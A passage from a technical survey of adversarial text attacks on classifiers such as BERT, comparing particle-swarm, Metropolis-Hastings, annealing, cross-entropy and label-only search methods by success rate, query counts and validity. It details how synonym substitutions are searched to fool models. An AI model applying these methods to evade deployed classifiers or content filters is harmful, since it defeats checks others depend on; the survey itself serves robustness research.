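| HowNet, swarm | 93.8%, 70.5%, 66% | 91.2%, 72.0%, 66% |
| Embeddings, genetic | 67.7%, 65.5%, 44% | 66.2%, 74.5%, 49% |
| WordNet, ranking (PWWS) | 73.3%, 72.0%, 53% | 64.6%, 66.5%, 43% |
| Embeddings, genetic, loosened | 90.3%, 59.5%, 54% | 83.5%, 56.5%, 47% |

The swarm attack didn't have the highest validity against either model, and its validity didn't differ significantly from that of the two standard attacks. With samples of 200, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be chance. The swarm attack's texts were significantly more valid than those of the loosened genetic attack, which gained most of its extra successes against BERT by changing the meaning of the text. Loosening the genetic attack raised its success rate against BERT by 17 points, but its estimated rate of valid successes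 fell by two points.

Workers labelled the original reviews correctly 90% of the time and did significantly worse on the reviews altered by each of the attacks. They mislabelled roughly three in ten of the swarm's successful adversarial reviews, although some of those reviews must be hard to label in any version.

The workers also rated how natural each text seemed, as 1 (machine-generated), 2 (not sure) or 3 (written by a person). The originals averaged 2.30 and the three standard attacks between 2.17 and 2.21. No difference was significant, either among the attacks or between the attacks and the originals. This may be due as much to the scale as to the texts, since even genuine reviews scored close to "not sure".

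By this estimate, the swarm attack still produced the most usable texts, because it succeeded much more often at about the same validity. But the three standard attacks differ in both their substitutes and their search methods, so the ratings can't show how much of that lead comes from the swarm search.

### The claim of efficiency

Zang and colleagues also claim that the swarm is more efficient than the genetic algorithm. They varied the maximum number of iterations and the population size, and the swarm had the higher success rate throughout. The gap was largest when both were small.

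The swarm makes more progress per iteration than the genetic algorithm, but the amount of work in an iteration varies. For a 20-word text with 11 substitutes per word, a mutation in TextAttack's swarm tests all 220 changes, while the genetic algorithm's Perturb routine tests only the 11 for the word it has drawn. If the original experiments used the same kind of mutation, the swarm made many more queries than the genetic algorithm in the same number of iterations.

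The difference in mutation could also explain why the swarm did best with few iterations and small populations. TextAttack's swarm scores every one-word change to the original before it builds the first population, then favours the most damaging ones. It therefore starts with the information that greedy search has after its first round. This makes it depend much less on chance than a genetic algorithm, which may never try changing the words that matter if it has only a few texts and iterations.

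The swarm's higher success rate with the same synonyms is well supported, but the experiment did not prove that it is more efficient. It neither compared the two algorithms' success rates at the same number of queries nor recorded how many queries each needed to reach the same success rate.

How much a particle swarm attack searches can vary between comparisons, because toolkits have different default settings. TextAttack's ready-made version of the attack uses 60 particles, as the paper does. OpenAttack's *Attackers API*, the documentation of a later toolkit from the same group at Tsinghua University, gives a default of 20, a third as many. Both toolkits allow 20 iterations.

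## Markov chain and other probabilistic sampling

Sampling in the strict sense starts from a defined probability distribution over texts, which a particle swarm lacks even though it makes random draws. The attacker gives every possible text a weight, which is high if the text reads fluently and the victim model gets it wrong. The attacker then draws texts with probabilities proportional to their weights, so good adversarial examples should come up much more often than poor ones.

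To turn the weights into probabilities, we would have to divide each one by the sum of the weights of all variants, and even a 20-word review with three substitutes per word has about a trillion variants. A Markov chain, which avoids computing this sum, is a sequence of texts in which each text is a random modification of the previous one and doesn't otherwise depend on earlier texts.

### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

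The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and took its general form in 1970, builds a chain that visits each text in proportion to its weight π. From the current text x, it proposes a new text x′ with probability g(x′ | x), and accepts the proposal with probability

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)]).

If the sampler rejects the proposal, the chain stays at x for another step. The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two weights, so the unknown sum cancels out. The g terms correct for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than the other, and they also cancel out if proposals are symmetric.

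Suppose a text's weight is its fluency multiplied by the probability of a wrong label, and a proposed change halves the fluency and triples that probability. With symmetric proposals, the acceptance ratio is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the chain always accepts the move. The ratio for the reverse move is 1/1.5, so the chain accepts it two times in three. In the long run, the chain spends three steps at the new text for every two at the old one. Moves in the two directions are then equally common (2 × 1 = 3 × 2/3), so the proportions stay constant.

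### MHA

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used this rule in an attack called MHA. Its target distribution is

π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(ỹ | x),

where LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives the text, and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the victim model gives a wrong label ỹ.

MHA goes through the words from left to right and then starts again. At each word it proposes a replacement, an insertion or a deletion, with preset probabilities. For a replacement, two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, select the 30 words that best fit the gap. The attack queries the victim with each one and draws one with probability proportional to π. For an insertion, it inserts a random word and then replaces it the same way. It stops when the label changes or after 200 proposals, which can take up to 6,000 queries.

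This is the black-box version. A white-box version also uses the victim model's gradients to select the 30 candidates. It favours words whose embeddings differ from the current word's in the direction that should raise the wrong label's probability. The white-box version only replaces words, because the effect of an insertion or deletion has no simple gradient.

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm on 1,000 IMDB reviews and 500 SNLI sentence pairs. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

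| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Queries | Perplexity | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 | – |
| IMDB, MHA black-box | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 | 17.9% |
| IMDB, MHA with gradients | 99.9% | 748 | 375 | 34.4% |
| SNLI, genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 | – |
| SNLI, MHA black-box | 86.6% | 682 | 359 | 9.7% |
| SNLI, MHA with gradients | 88.6% | 525 | 332 | 13.3% |

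On IMDB, the black-box version of MHA used only 4% fewer queries than the genetic algorithm, and the large reduction came from using gradients. On SNLI, the black-box version did clearly better than the genetic algorithm, but it wasn't required to preserve meaning. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second is "a male has a device near his mouth". MHA changed the second to "a man has a device near his car", which switched the model's prediction from entailment to neutral. The new prediction is correct, so the changed pair isn't an adversarial example.

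Yoo and colleagues objected to the comparison because the genetic algorithm had to preserve meaning and MHA did not. They also left MHA out of their benchmark because they couldn't replicate its results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MHA can change the meaning of a text, and suggest limiting the embedding distance between old and new words. On IMDB, they barred MHA from changing sentiment words and negations, and volunteers judged about 99% of 40 black-box examples to be genuinely adversarial. They report no check of the labels on SNLI, where MHA's advantage was largest.

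### Fraud's Bargain Attack

Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, also insert, remove and substitute words, but they include similarity of meaning in the target distribution. Each step of their attack, FBA, makes three draws:

1. It draws an action: insertion with probability 0.2, substitution with probability 0.6, or removal with probability 0.2.
2. It draws a position, with a probability proportional to e raised to the fall in the true label's logit when that word is deleted. A logit is the model's raw score for a label, before conversion to a probability.
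3. For a substitution or insertion, it draws a word. Substitutes come from a masked language model and from neighbours in an embedding space, with equal total weight. Inserted words come from the language model alone.

The sampler is about 20 times as likely to pick a word whose deletion lowers the logit by 5 as one whose deletion lowers it by 2, but it can pick any word. Implemented exactly, it needs about one query per word for every new text, because changing the text changes how much deleting each word lowers the logit.

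The weight of a text is R + λ·Sem, where Sem is its similarity to the original and λ sets how much similarity counts. R is one minus the probability of the true label, capped at 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Once that probability falls to 1/K, the label has changed, and only greater similarity can raise the weight.

Adding the two terms makes the chain less selective than multiplying them would. Suppose λ is 1, the similarity stays at 0.9, and a change raises R from 0.05 to 0.50. The weight rises from 0.95 to 1.40, a ratio of about 1.5, whereas the product would grow tenfold. With symmetric proposals, the chain would accept a proposal to reverse this large improvement about two times in three. FBA compensates by recording the texts it visits and returning the successful one with the fewest changes.

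Without the acceptance rule, the same random edits fooled a BERT-type classifier on 21% of AG's News texts, compared with 82% for the full attack.

Ni and colleagues also prove that the edits can turn any text into any other, by inserting every word of the new text and then removing every word of the old one. They call this property aperiodicity, though its usual name is irreducibility. It means that the chain can reach every adversarial example, but not necessarily in a reasonable time.

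### The Reversible Jump Attack

In later work, Ni and colleagues made the number of changed words itself part of the draw. Their Reversible Jump Attack (RJA) uses a version of Metropolis-Hastings for problems in which the number of unknowns can vary. Each step proposes either one more changed word or one fewer. If the saliencies of the changed words add up to l₁ and those of the unchanged words to l₂, the chance of proposing one more is

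e^(l₂) / (e^(l₁) + e^(l₂)).

With l₁ = 2 and l₂ = 3, that is 73%. RJA then picks the word to change or restore uniformly at random from those available, so saliency affects how many words change but not which ones. A new substitute must be a HowNet synonym and one of a masked language model's top suggestions. The weight is the probability of a wrong label multiplied by the similarity to the original.

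Heavily altered texts far outnumber lightly altered ones, which makes it harder for an attack to keep the number of changes small. A 20-word review with three possible substitutes per word has 1,710 variants with two changes and 30,780 with three. A chain that followed its target distribution would spend more time on the variants with three changes unless the third change cut the average weight about 18-fold, and one more synonym rarely lowers similarity that much.

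Ni and colleagues therefore added a second procedure, Metropolis-Hastings Modification Reduction (MMR), which proposes restoring each changed word to the original with probability 1/(1 + e^I), where I is the word's saliency. The probability is 50% for a saliency of 0 and 12% for a saliency of 2. MMR then proposes new substitutes for the words that are still changed. It applies the acceptance rule to each set of proposals.

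The table gives results against BERT-type classifiers from the FBA and RJA papers, with PWWS as the ranking-based reference. Each cell lists the success rate, the share of words changed and the perplexity. Emotion is a dataset of short messages in six classes.

| Attack | Emotion | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 91.8%, 10.2%, 333 | 93.9%, 17.2%, 214 | 94.1%, 6.2%, 88 |
| MHA | 77.1%, 10.2%, 311 | 84.5%, 17.2%, 210 | 79.9%, 6.9%, 160 |
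| FBA | 99.2%, 7.3%, 229 | 99.3%, 10.1%, 142 | 100%, 5.9%, 60 |
| RJA | 97.1%, 8.5%, 281 | 96.4%, 15.3%, 201 | 92.1%, 5.9%, 77 |
| RJA with MMR | 97.3%, 7.1%, 221 | 98.7%, 11.2%, 169 | 100%, 4.3%, 61 |

FBA and RJA with MMR beat PWWS on all three measures in almost every case, but they also chose from different substitute words. One FBA experiment suggests that the choice of substitutes matters a great deal. When Ni and colleagues drew FBA's candidate words from WordNet, its success rate against a smaller neural network on AG's News fell from 93% to 55%. PWWS, which always uses WordNet, reached 85% on the same task.

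Both samplers are slow. On the Emotion dataset, FBA took 120 seconds per text, RJA 67 seconds, and RJA with MMR 56 seconds, while PWWS took 0.7 seconds. At those speeds, attacking 1,000 short messages would take about 33 hours with FBA and 12 minutes with PWWS.

The baseline figures in the FBA and RJA papers conflict, so they need caution, and small differences between the two attacks mean little. The FBA paper lists 414.0 seconds for the faster genetic algorithm of Jia and colleagues and 162.4 for A2T, while the RJA paper lists 414.0 seconds for MHA and 162.4 for the faster genetic algorithm. The particle swarm's success rate on AG's News is 68% in one paper and 93% in the other, apparently against the same classifier.

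### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing uses nearly the same acceptance rule but becomes stricter as it runs. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning*, call their version ATGSL-SA. It tries to minimise

s = P(true label) + 0.01 × (words changed) + 0.1 × (1 − similarity).

At each step, the attack replaces the word at a random position with the WordNet or HowNet substitute that most lowers the true label's probability. If s falls, the attack keeps the change. If s rises by Δ, the attack keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At the starting temperature of 0.1, the attack has a 61% chance of keeping a change that raises s by 0.05. At the minimum of 0.01, the chance is less than 1%. The temperature generally falls during the run, but rises again when a new text is closer in meaning to the original.

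Against BERT, ATGSL-SA succeeded on 94.1% of MR reviews, compared with 85.7% for PWWS. Its success rate fell to 89.6% without HowNet, so roughly half of its lead over PWWS came from the extra substitutes HowNet supplies. On IMDB, Li and colleagues report that ATGSL-SA took 54,132 seconds (15 hours) for 1,000 test texts, or about 54 seconds per review. PWWS took 5.1 hours and TextFooler took 2.6.

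To reduce the running time, they trained a language model to imitate the annealing search. Attacks with this model took less than half as long on MR and a sixth as long on IMDB, with success rates of 97.4% and 94.3%. But training it for each dataset required 40,000 successful adversarial texts from the slow search. At the speed reported for MR, generating those would take about four days. The trained model saves roughly 4.8 seconds per MR review, so it would have to attack some 74,000 reviews to recover that time.

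### The cross-entropy attack

*Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation* (Ni, Gong and Liu, 2025) uses the cross-entropy method, which began as a way to estimate the probability of very unlikely events. The attack treats a successful adversarial text as such an event. It adjusts the probabilities from which it draws whole texts, instead of modifying one text repeatedly with a Markov chain.

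Every word has a list of options, all equally likely at first. The attack then repeats three steps for up to 50 rounds:

1. It draws 100 texts, choosing the option at each position independently.
2. It scores each text by how badly the victim does on it, multiplied by its similarity to the original.
3. It keeps the better half, and sets each option's new probability to its share of the kept texts.

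At the end it takes the most probable option at every position.

This method can find the pair of changes that greedy search missed in the earlier example, where a and b had little effect separately but a large effect together. Suppose half of the first 100 texts contain a, half contain b, and about 25 contain both. Those 25 should all be in the better half. If the other 25 places go to the remaining texts at random, about 8 of them contain a. The share of texts with a then rises from 50% to 33 out of 50, or 66%, as does the share with b. In the next round, about 44 texts contain both.

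Against BERT, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on 98.0% of AG's News texts, compared with 95.1% for RJA, and changed almost the same share of words. On SST-2, their success rates were nearly equal, at 96.5% and 96.4%. Ni and colleagues also ran a particle swarm and the reversible jump sampler with the cross-entropy attack's scoring function, and both succeeded less often than the cross-entropy attack. The cross-entropy attack can run using only the target model's predicted labels.

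The reported times are 7.1 seconds per text on Emotion and 3.2 on IMDB, which would make this method far faster than FBA or RJA. These figures are odd, though, because IMDB reviews are about 15 times as long as Emotion messages and should take longer. The same table also lists PWWS at 23.1 seconds on Emotion, while the two earlier papers report 0.7. A full run also needs 5,000 queries. Drawing the texts in batches speeds up processing but doesn't reduce that number.

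### Combinations outside the ranking

One argument for these samplers is that a fixed ranking excludes good combinations of words. If each word in a 20-word text has one substitute, an attack that works down a ranking tries at most 20 combinations, replacing the top word, then the top two, and so on. A sampler can reach any of the 1,048,575 possible combinations.

Ni and colleagues give the example "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". PWWS changed three words, including "not" and "hate", but did not fool the model. RJA with MMR fooled it by changing "because" to "as", although "because" ranked eighth of the ten words by saliency.

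The example is good evidence against ranking words by saliency but weaker evidence for sampling, because greedy search over all positions would have found the same change in its first round if "as" had been among its substitutes. Ni and colleagues also criticise ranking attacks for fixing the number of changed words in advance, but PWWS and TextFooler stop when the label changes.

In *R&R*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether accepting worse texts helps. Their attack repeatedly masks three neighbouring words and draws new ones from BERT. It scores the result for fluency, similarity and misclassification, and accepts a fall of Δ in the score with probability e^(−Δ). Every ten steps, it undoes any edit that the misclassification doesn't depend on. When they changed only the acceptance rule, so that the attack kept only improvements, it succeeded less often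 on both datasets they tested. They attribute this to the attack getting stuck in local optima.

The drawback of this freedom is that many proposals are rejected. At MHA's acceptance rate on SNLI, the chain rejects about nine proposals for each one it accepts, and a rejected replacement uses as many queries as an accepted one. If every proposal took 30 queries, the average black-box attack on SNLI would have made about 23 proposals and accepted two. Better proposals raise the acceptance rate, as gradients did for MHA, but a black-box attacker has to use queries to get the information needed to make them.

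The steps of a chain also have to run one after another, because each step starts from the text the previous one ended with. An attacker can reduce the total wait by running several chains in parallel, but each chain still has the same number of steps. Xu and colleagues rewrote 50 copies of each text in parallel on a GPU, for up to 200 steps. Their attack still averaged 15.8 seconds per MR review against BERT, compared with 0.45 seconds for TextFooler.

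## Attacks that see only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't rank words by saliency in the usual way, by deleting each one in turn, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label. On a 20-word review, the attacker may well make 20 queries and get a saliency score of zero for every word. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, conclude that ranking by deletion is useless in this setting.

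*TextDecepter* (2020), an early label-only attack, gets around the problem by finding an important sentence first and then an important word within it.

Most later attacks start from a heavily altered text that the model already misclassifies, then restore original words or find closer substitutes for as long as the error persists. This helps because, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *TextHacker*, a few synonyms rarely make the model misclassify an original text but often make it classify an adversarial text correctly again. Queries about the adversarial text are therefore more informative. A yes-or-no answer that the attacker could have predicted with 98% certainty carries about 0.14 bits of information, while one with even odds carries 1 bit.

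### From a random start back towards the original

The label-only attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, which later papers call HLBB, HLA or HLGA, set the pattern. It allows up to 50 neighbours of each word from the counter-fitted embeddings, with the same part of speech, and has three stages:

1. It replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes, and gives up after replacing 30% of the words.
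2. It restores each replaced word on its own and notes which restorations leave the model in error. It then makes these restorations one after another, starting with the one that brings the text closest to the original, and stops before the label would return to the correct one.
3. It runs a genetic algorithm whose fitness score is similarity to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. Every text it keeps must fool the model.

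Suppose the random start replaced words a, b and c. The model still misclassifies the text if the attack restores only a or only c, but not if it restores only b. The attack restores a, then tries restoring c as well. If that brings back the correct label, the attack keeps the substitutes for b and c. This has taken five queries.

A mutation in the third stage picks a replaced word and restores the original. If the model then predicts the correct label, the attack queries it with every synonym and keeps the misclassified text most similar to the original text. One mutation can therefore take 51 queries, and a generation of 30 texts can take about 1,500. Maheshwary and colleagues allowed up to 100 generations and reported no query counts.

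The label-only attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1% and changed 3.1% of the words, while TextFooler, which used scores, left accuracy at 13.6% and changed 6.1%. On MR, accuracy fell to 7.4% under the label-only attack and 11.5% under TextFooler. These results don't show that labels are as useful as scores, because the label-only attack had no query limit and kept improving each text after the first success, whereas TextFooler stops there.

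The next table gives the share of words changed and the similarity to the original after different combinations of stages, against BERT.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Random start, restoring | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| Random start, genetic algorithm | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

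Restoring original words achieves roughly 80% of the total reduction in changed words and takes at most two queries per replaced word. The genetic algorithm needs more computation and mainly improves the replacements that remain. It ran at least five times more slowly without the restoring stage.

### TextHoaxer: one text instead of a population

In 2022, Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, argued that a population wastes queries because the attack repeats the same operations on many texts. TextHoaxer improves a single text. It represents the changes as a matrix with one row per word, where row p_i is the difference between the embedding of the current word and that of the original. A row of zeros means that the word is unchanged. The attack tries to minimise

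−similarity + 0.1 × Σ‖p_i‖² + 0.1 × Σ|γ_i|,

where γ_i is the size of row i. The squared term favours substitutes close to the original words, and the last term pushes whole rows to zero, which restores words.

In each round, TextHoaxer adds random noise to the matrix and converts the result back into a text. It makes the largest changes first, using the synonym nearest to each new vector, and stops as soon as the label is wrong. If this text is more similar to the original than the current one is, the attack shifts the matrix in the direction of the noise, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The attacker can run the sentence encoder without querying the victim, so it queries the victim only to check whether it still misclassifies a text.

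With 1,000 queries per text against BERT, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words in MR reviews and reached a similarity of 0.67, compared with 14.5% and 0.63 for the genetic attack. On IMDB the gap in words changed was smaller, 5.2% compared with 5.6%. The success rates were identical because every attack began with the same random replacement, and later steps can't undo a success. Success rates in such comparisons therefore depend only on the random start, so the searches have to be compared by the quality of the texts they produce.

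It isn't clear that TextHoaxer beats the genetic attack. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the same five classification datasets, and against BERT the genetic attack produced better texts on four of them. On AG's News, the genetic attack changed 13.3% of the words and TextHoaxer 15.4%, whereas Ye and colleagues had reported 17.8% and 15.8%. Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that random noise gives a poor estimate of which way to move.

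Their own attack changed only 10.1%. For each word, it tests a small sample of synonyms to find one that keeps the model's prediction wrong. It then tries only the synonyms closer to that one than to the original word, so it doesn't have to test every synonym.

### TextHacker: learning which words matter

TextHacker uses the label changes themselves to estimate word importance. It keeps a table with a weight for every original word and every substitute, all starting at zero. In each step, it takes up to five replaced words, favouring positions with low total weights, and swaps each for the original or another substitute. It then queries the model and updates the weights:

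- If the model still errs, each new word gains 0.5 and each old word loses 1. The position's total falls by 0.5, because the old word turned out not to be needed.
- If the label is correct again, each new word loses 0.5 and each old word gains 1. The position's total rises by 0.5, because the old word was helping to fool the model.

After one observation of each kind, the attack is about 1.6 times as likely to pick the unneeded position as the needed one. The evidence is noisy because the attack attributes each label to all the words in that step. Every eight steps, the attack mixes pairs of texts from a population of four, using the weights to decide which parent's word to take.

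Yu and colleagues gave every attack 2,000 queries and four substitutes per word, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 25% of the words. This limit makes the success rates informative, because a random start alone often changes more words than that. These are the success rates and shares of words changed against BERT, with similarity given only for IMDB.

| Attack | AG's News | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
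|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only genetic attack | 54.7%, 13.4% | 65.8%, 11.4% | 57.1%, 8.2% | 77.0%, 4.8%, 0.85 |
| TextHoaxer | 52.0%, 12.8% | 67.1%, 11.1% | 58.3%, 8.5% | 78.8%, 5.1%, 0.86 |
| TextHacker | 63.2%, 11.9% | 73.1%, 11.4% | 63.2%, 6.7% | 81.5%, 3.4%, 0.82 |
| Genetic algorithm of 2018, with scores | 40.5%, 13.4% | 65.6%, 10.9% | 36.6%, 8.6% | 50.9%, 5.0%, 0.79 |
| Particle swarm, with scores | 45.8%, 12.1% | 74.4%, 10.7% | 47.9%, 7.5% | 60.3%, 3.7%, 0.82 |

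TextHacker has the highest success rate of the label-only attacks on every dataset. Its learned weights mostly reduce the number of words it changes. Without them, success on IMDB fell only from 81.5% to 79.6%, but the share of words changed rose from 3.4% to 6.2%.

TextHacker's apparent advantage over attacks that see scores depends on the settings. In a separate test on IMDB, the 2018 genetic algorithm with a population of four succeeded on 88.2% of the texts, more than TextHacker, though it changed 9.4% of the words. With a population of 30, it succeeded on 35.5%, because each generation used so much of the budget.

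TextHacker's lead over TextHoaxer also depends on what counts as a success. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries, required a similarity of at least 0.9 and let the attacks change at most 10% of the words. Under these limits, TextHoaxer succeeded more often than TextHacker in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and victim model. Against DistilBERT on Yelp, TextHoaxer's success rate was 63.8% and TextHacker's was 19.0%. This is probably because TextHoaxer tries to increase similarity, while TextHacker counts only changed words.

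A weaker attack can fool the model on texts where stronger ones fail. When Chen and colleagues searched for the best sequence of three attacks to run on each text, the winning sequence ended with TextHacker. On SST-2 against a convolutional network, that sequence succeeded on 52.3% of the texts within a shared budget of 1,000 queries, compared with 36.5% for the best single attack.

With very few queries, the attacks succeed at nearly the same rate. Zhu and colleagues limited each attack to 100 queries and 10% changed words, and against BERT on MR, the genetic attack, TextHoaxer and TextHacker all succeeded on 26.5% to 27.0% of the texts. 100 queries probably produce too few label changes for TextHacker to fill its table with useful weights.

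### LBA: deciding before querying

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule to small query budgets. It starts with the same random replacement and restoring, then repeatedly picks one of the replaced positions at random and proposes a random synonym for it. Unlike MHA, which queries the victim model about every candidate, LBA first decides whether to accept a proposal and queries the model only if it accepts.

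LBA weights each text by the product of two estimates, the importance of the position that has just changed and the quality of the text. To estimate importance, it counts how often changes at each position have coincided with a wrong label and passes the counts through a softmax, so a few extra cases raise the weight sharply. The quality estimate combines similarity, the number of restored words, grammar and fluency.

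This is a looser procedure than true Metropolis-Hastings sampling. The weights change as the counts grow, so the chain has no fixed distribution to sample from. The correction for uneven proposals also uses similarity instead of the probability of proposing each word. LBA chooses only among the positions that its starting text changed, although Guo and colleagues say that sampling can cover all combinations of positions. If the starting text changed five words of a 20-word review, LBA can reach only 32 of the more than one million combinations.

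Guo and colleagues compared attacks at several query budgets, which include the queries used to find the random starting text. As in the TextHoaxer experiments, all the attacks begin from the same starting text, so they have the same success rate. The last three columns show the share of words changed and the similarity when the attacks target BERT.

| Dataset and budget | Success, all attacks | Genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LBA |
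|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 90.7% | 31.0%, 0.72 | 21.6%, 0.79 | 14.0%, 0.85 |
| MR, 150 queries | 94.6% | 24.1%, 0.78 | 15.8%, 0.85 | 12.1%, 0.87 |
| AG's News, 200 queries | 86.0% | 35.1%, 0.70 | 18.1%, 0.84 | 13.7%, 0.85 |
| Yelp, 400 queries | 99.4% | 25.3%, 0.78 | 13.7%, 0.89 | 7.3%, 0.94 |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 93.3% | 18.8%, 0.88 | 8.8%, 0.95 | 3.7%, 0.98 |

LBA changed the fewest words in every row of the table, and on MR it did better with 50 queries than TextHoaxer did with 150. Guo and colleagues didn't test TextHacker, the competing attack whose method is most similar to LBA's.

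The genetic attack's results look suspiciously poor. It changed 18.8% of the words in IMDB reviews, but Ye and colleagues had reported 5.6% for the same attack, dataset and budget, and Liu, Xu and colleagues had reported 3.4%, apparently also with 1,000 queries. Counting the starting queries toward the budget can't explain much of the gap, because one pass of random replacement and restoring takes at most about 200 queries on a 215-word review. Differences in the copies of BERT and the sampled texts may also explain some of it. LBA's 3.7% is not a clear improvement on the older figures.

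Many of the altered texts also no longer matched their original label. Ten volunteers judged 50 MR texts from each attack, made with 100 queries. They chose the original label 70.4% of the time for LBA, 66.0% for TextHoaxer and 62.8% for the genetic attack. Guo and colleagues give no human figure for unaltered reviews, but GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of those correctly and only 66.2% of LBA's versions made with 50 queries. On IMDB, where LBA changes a much smaller share of the words, the volunteers chose the original label 90.6% of the time.

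### Where ranking and sampling meet

LimeAttack shows that an attacker can also use labels to rank words by importance without starting from a text the model already misclassifies. It makes as many copies of the original as the text has words, and masks several random words in each copy. Some copies change the label even though deleting any single word would not. The attack then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, and uses the coefficients as importance scores. On a 20-word review this takes 20 queries, the same number as deleting each word in turn.

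The attack then uses a beam search of width ten to replace words in order of importance. Because it has no probabilities to compare, it keeps the most similar texts, the least similar and some random ones. With a limit of 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, it succeeded on 39.3% of the texts, compared with 30.1% when it took the words in random order. Both versions used about 155 queries per text.

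An attacker who sees only labels usually has to change several words together, or start from a text the model already gets wrong, to learn anything useful, and these attacks choose such tests at random. An attacker who sees scores can rank words by testing them one at a time, without random draws. LimeAttack samples first and then works down a ranking. TextHacker and LBA do both at once, using each answer to update the estimated importance of a position, which affects what they try next. In the examples Yu and colleagues examined, the most important words were the same whether judged by TextHacker's weights or by BERT's own probabilities.

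All these attacks are sampling-based by the definition used here, but that no longer helps much in predicting how many queries they need. With 50 queries per MR review, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the texts even though it could see scores, because it had to use about 20 queries on its ranking before it could replace anything. The random start succeeded on 90.7% with labels alone. TextFooler's texts were slightly closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.88 against 0.85 for LBA, and it presumably had stricter constraints to meet.

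## Where the running time goes

The number of queries grows at a different rate in each of the main score-based methods, and Yoo and colleagues give a formula for each one. Each formula is the number of texts the method tests in a round multiplied by the number of rounds.

### Counting the queries

Suppose a text has W words, each with T substitutes, and the attack can change each word only once. The examples use a 20-word text with three substitutes per word, and an attack that never fools the model and so runs to the end.

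A saliency ranking takes W queries, one for each deleted word. The attack then tests T substitutes for each word, for a total of W + W·T queries. With 20 words and 3 substitutes per word, that is 20 + 60 = 80. Growth formulas leave out constant factors and smaller terms, so the total is written as W·T. PWWS has the same growth formula but a higher count, because it tests every substitute while ranking, and the version in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark tests them again during replacement. That version can need 20 + 60 + 60 = 140 queries.

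With W words to change and T possible changes for each, greedy search tests W·T changes in the first round, (W − 1)·T in the second, and so on until no word is left. The total is T·W(W + 1)/2, or 630 queries, and it grows as W²·T.

A beam search of width b starts from a single text, so its first round also takes W·T queries. Every later round extends b texts instead of one. With a width of 8, the first round takes 60 queries and the later rounds take 8 × 570, for a total of 4,620. The total grows roughly as b·W²·T.

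The genetic algorithm picks one word in each child and tests T substitutes for it. A population of p texts run for g generations therefore takes g·p·T queries. With 60 texts, 20 generations and 3 substitutes per word, the total is 3,600 queries.

The particle swarm tests the substitutes at all W positions whenever it mutates a particle. Its formula is therefore g·p·W·T, which gives 72,000.

| Method | Growth | Upper bound, 20 words | Upper bound, 200 words |
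|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | W·T | 80 | 800 |
| Greedy search | W²·T | 630 | 60,300 |
| Beam search, width 8 | b·W²·T | 4,620 | 478,200 |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T | 72,000 | 720,000 |

When the text is ten times as long, the ranking needs ten times as many queries and greedy search needs almost a hundred times as many, but the genetic algorithm's bound stays the same. The ranking has to test every word at least once. For the genetic algorithm, the attacker fixes the number of tests in advance by choosing the population size and the number of generations. With these settings, greedy search has a higher bound than the genetic algorithm for any text of 49 words or more, and the ranking reaches the genetic algorithm's bound at 900 words.

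The fixed bound makes the search less thorough on long texts. A full run makes 1,240 mutations, which is 62 per word in the 20-word text but only about six per word in the 200-word text. To search the longer text as thoroughly, the attacker would have to enlarge the population or add generations, and the running time would then grow with length.

Yoo and colleagues plotted the number of queries against text length and found that, as expected, it grew quadratically for greedy and beam search and linearly for the ranking methods. The two population methods used the most queries on short texts, where the population size p and the number of generations g are large relative to the number of words W.

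### Why the swarm tests every word

The factor W comes from the swarm's mutation step, as TextAttack's code shows. The genetic algorithm picks a word without querying the model, but the swarm favours the positions where a substitute would help most, and finding them requires testing every substitute at every position.

One mutation takes as many queries as the first round of greedy search, and a full run contains up to 1,200 mutations. In a code comment, a developer describes mutation as very slow and as the main cause of the attack's growing memory use. Building the first population takes only 60 queries, because all 60 particles share a single scan.

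The LEAP variant in TextAttack has the same extra factor because it has to score every change. Drawing the position before querying would avoid this, but, like the genetic algorithm, the swarm would then choose where to mutate without using the model's scores.

### Why real runs depart from the formulas

Most successful attacks stop long before these limits. If greedy search fools the model with its second change, it has used 117 queries instead of 630. In TextAttack, however, greedy and beam search can't stop in the middle of a round, because the code scores all the candidates before checking whether any succeeded. If the first of 60 candidates fools the model, the attack still queries the model on the other 59.

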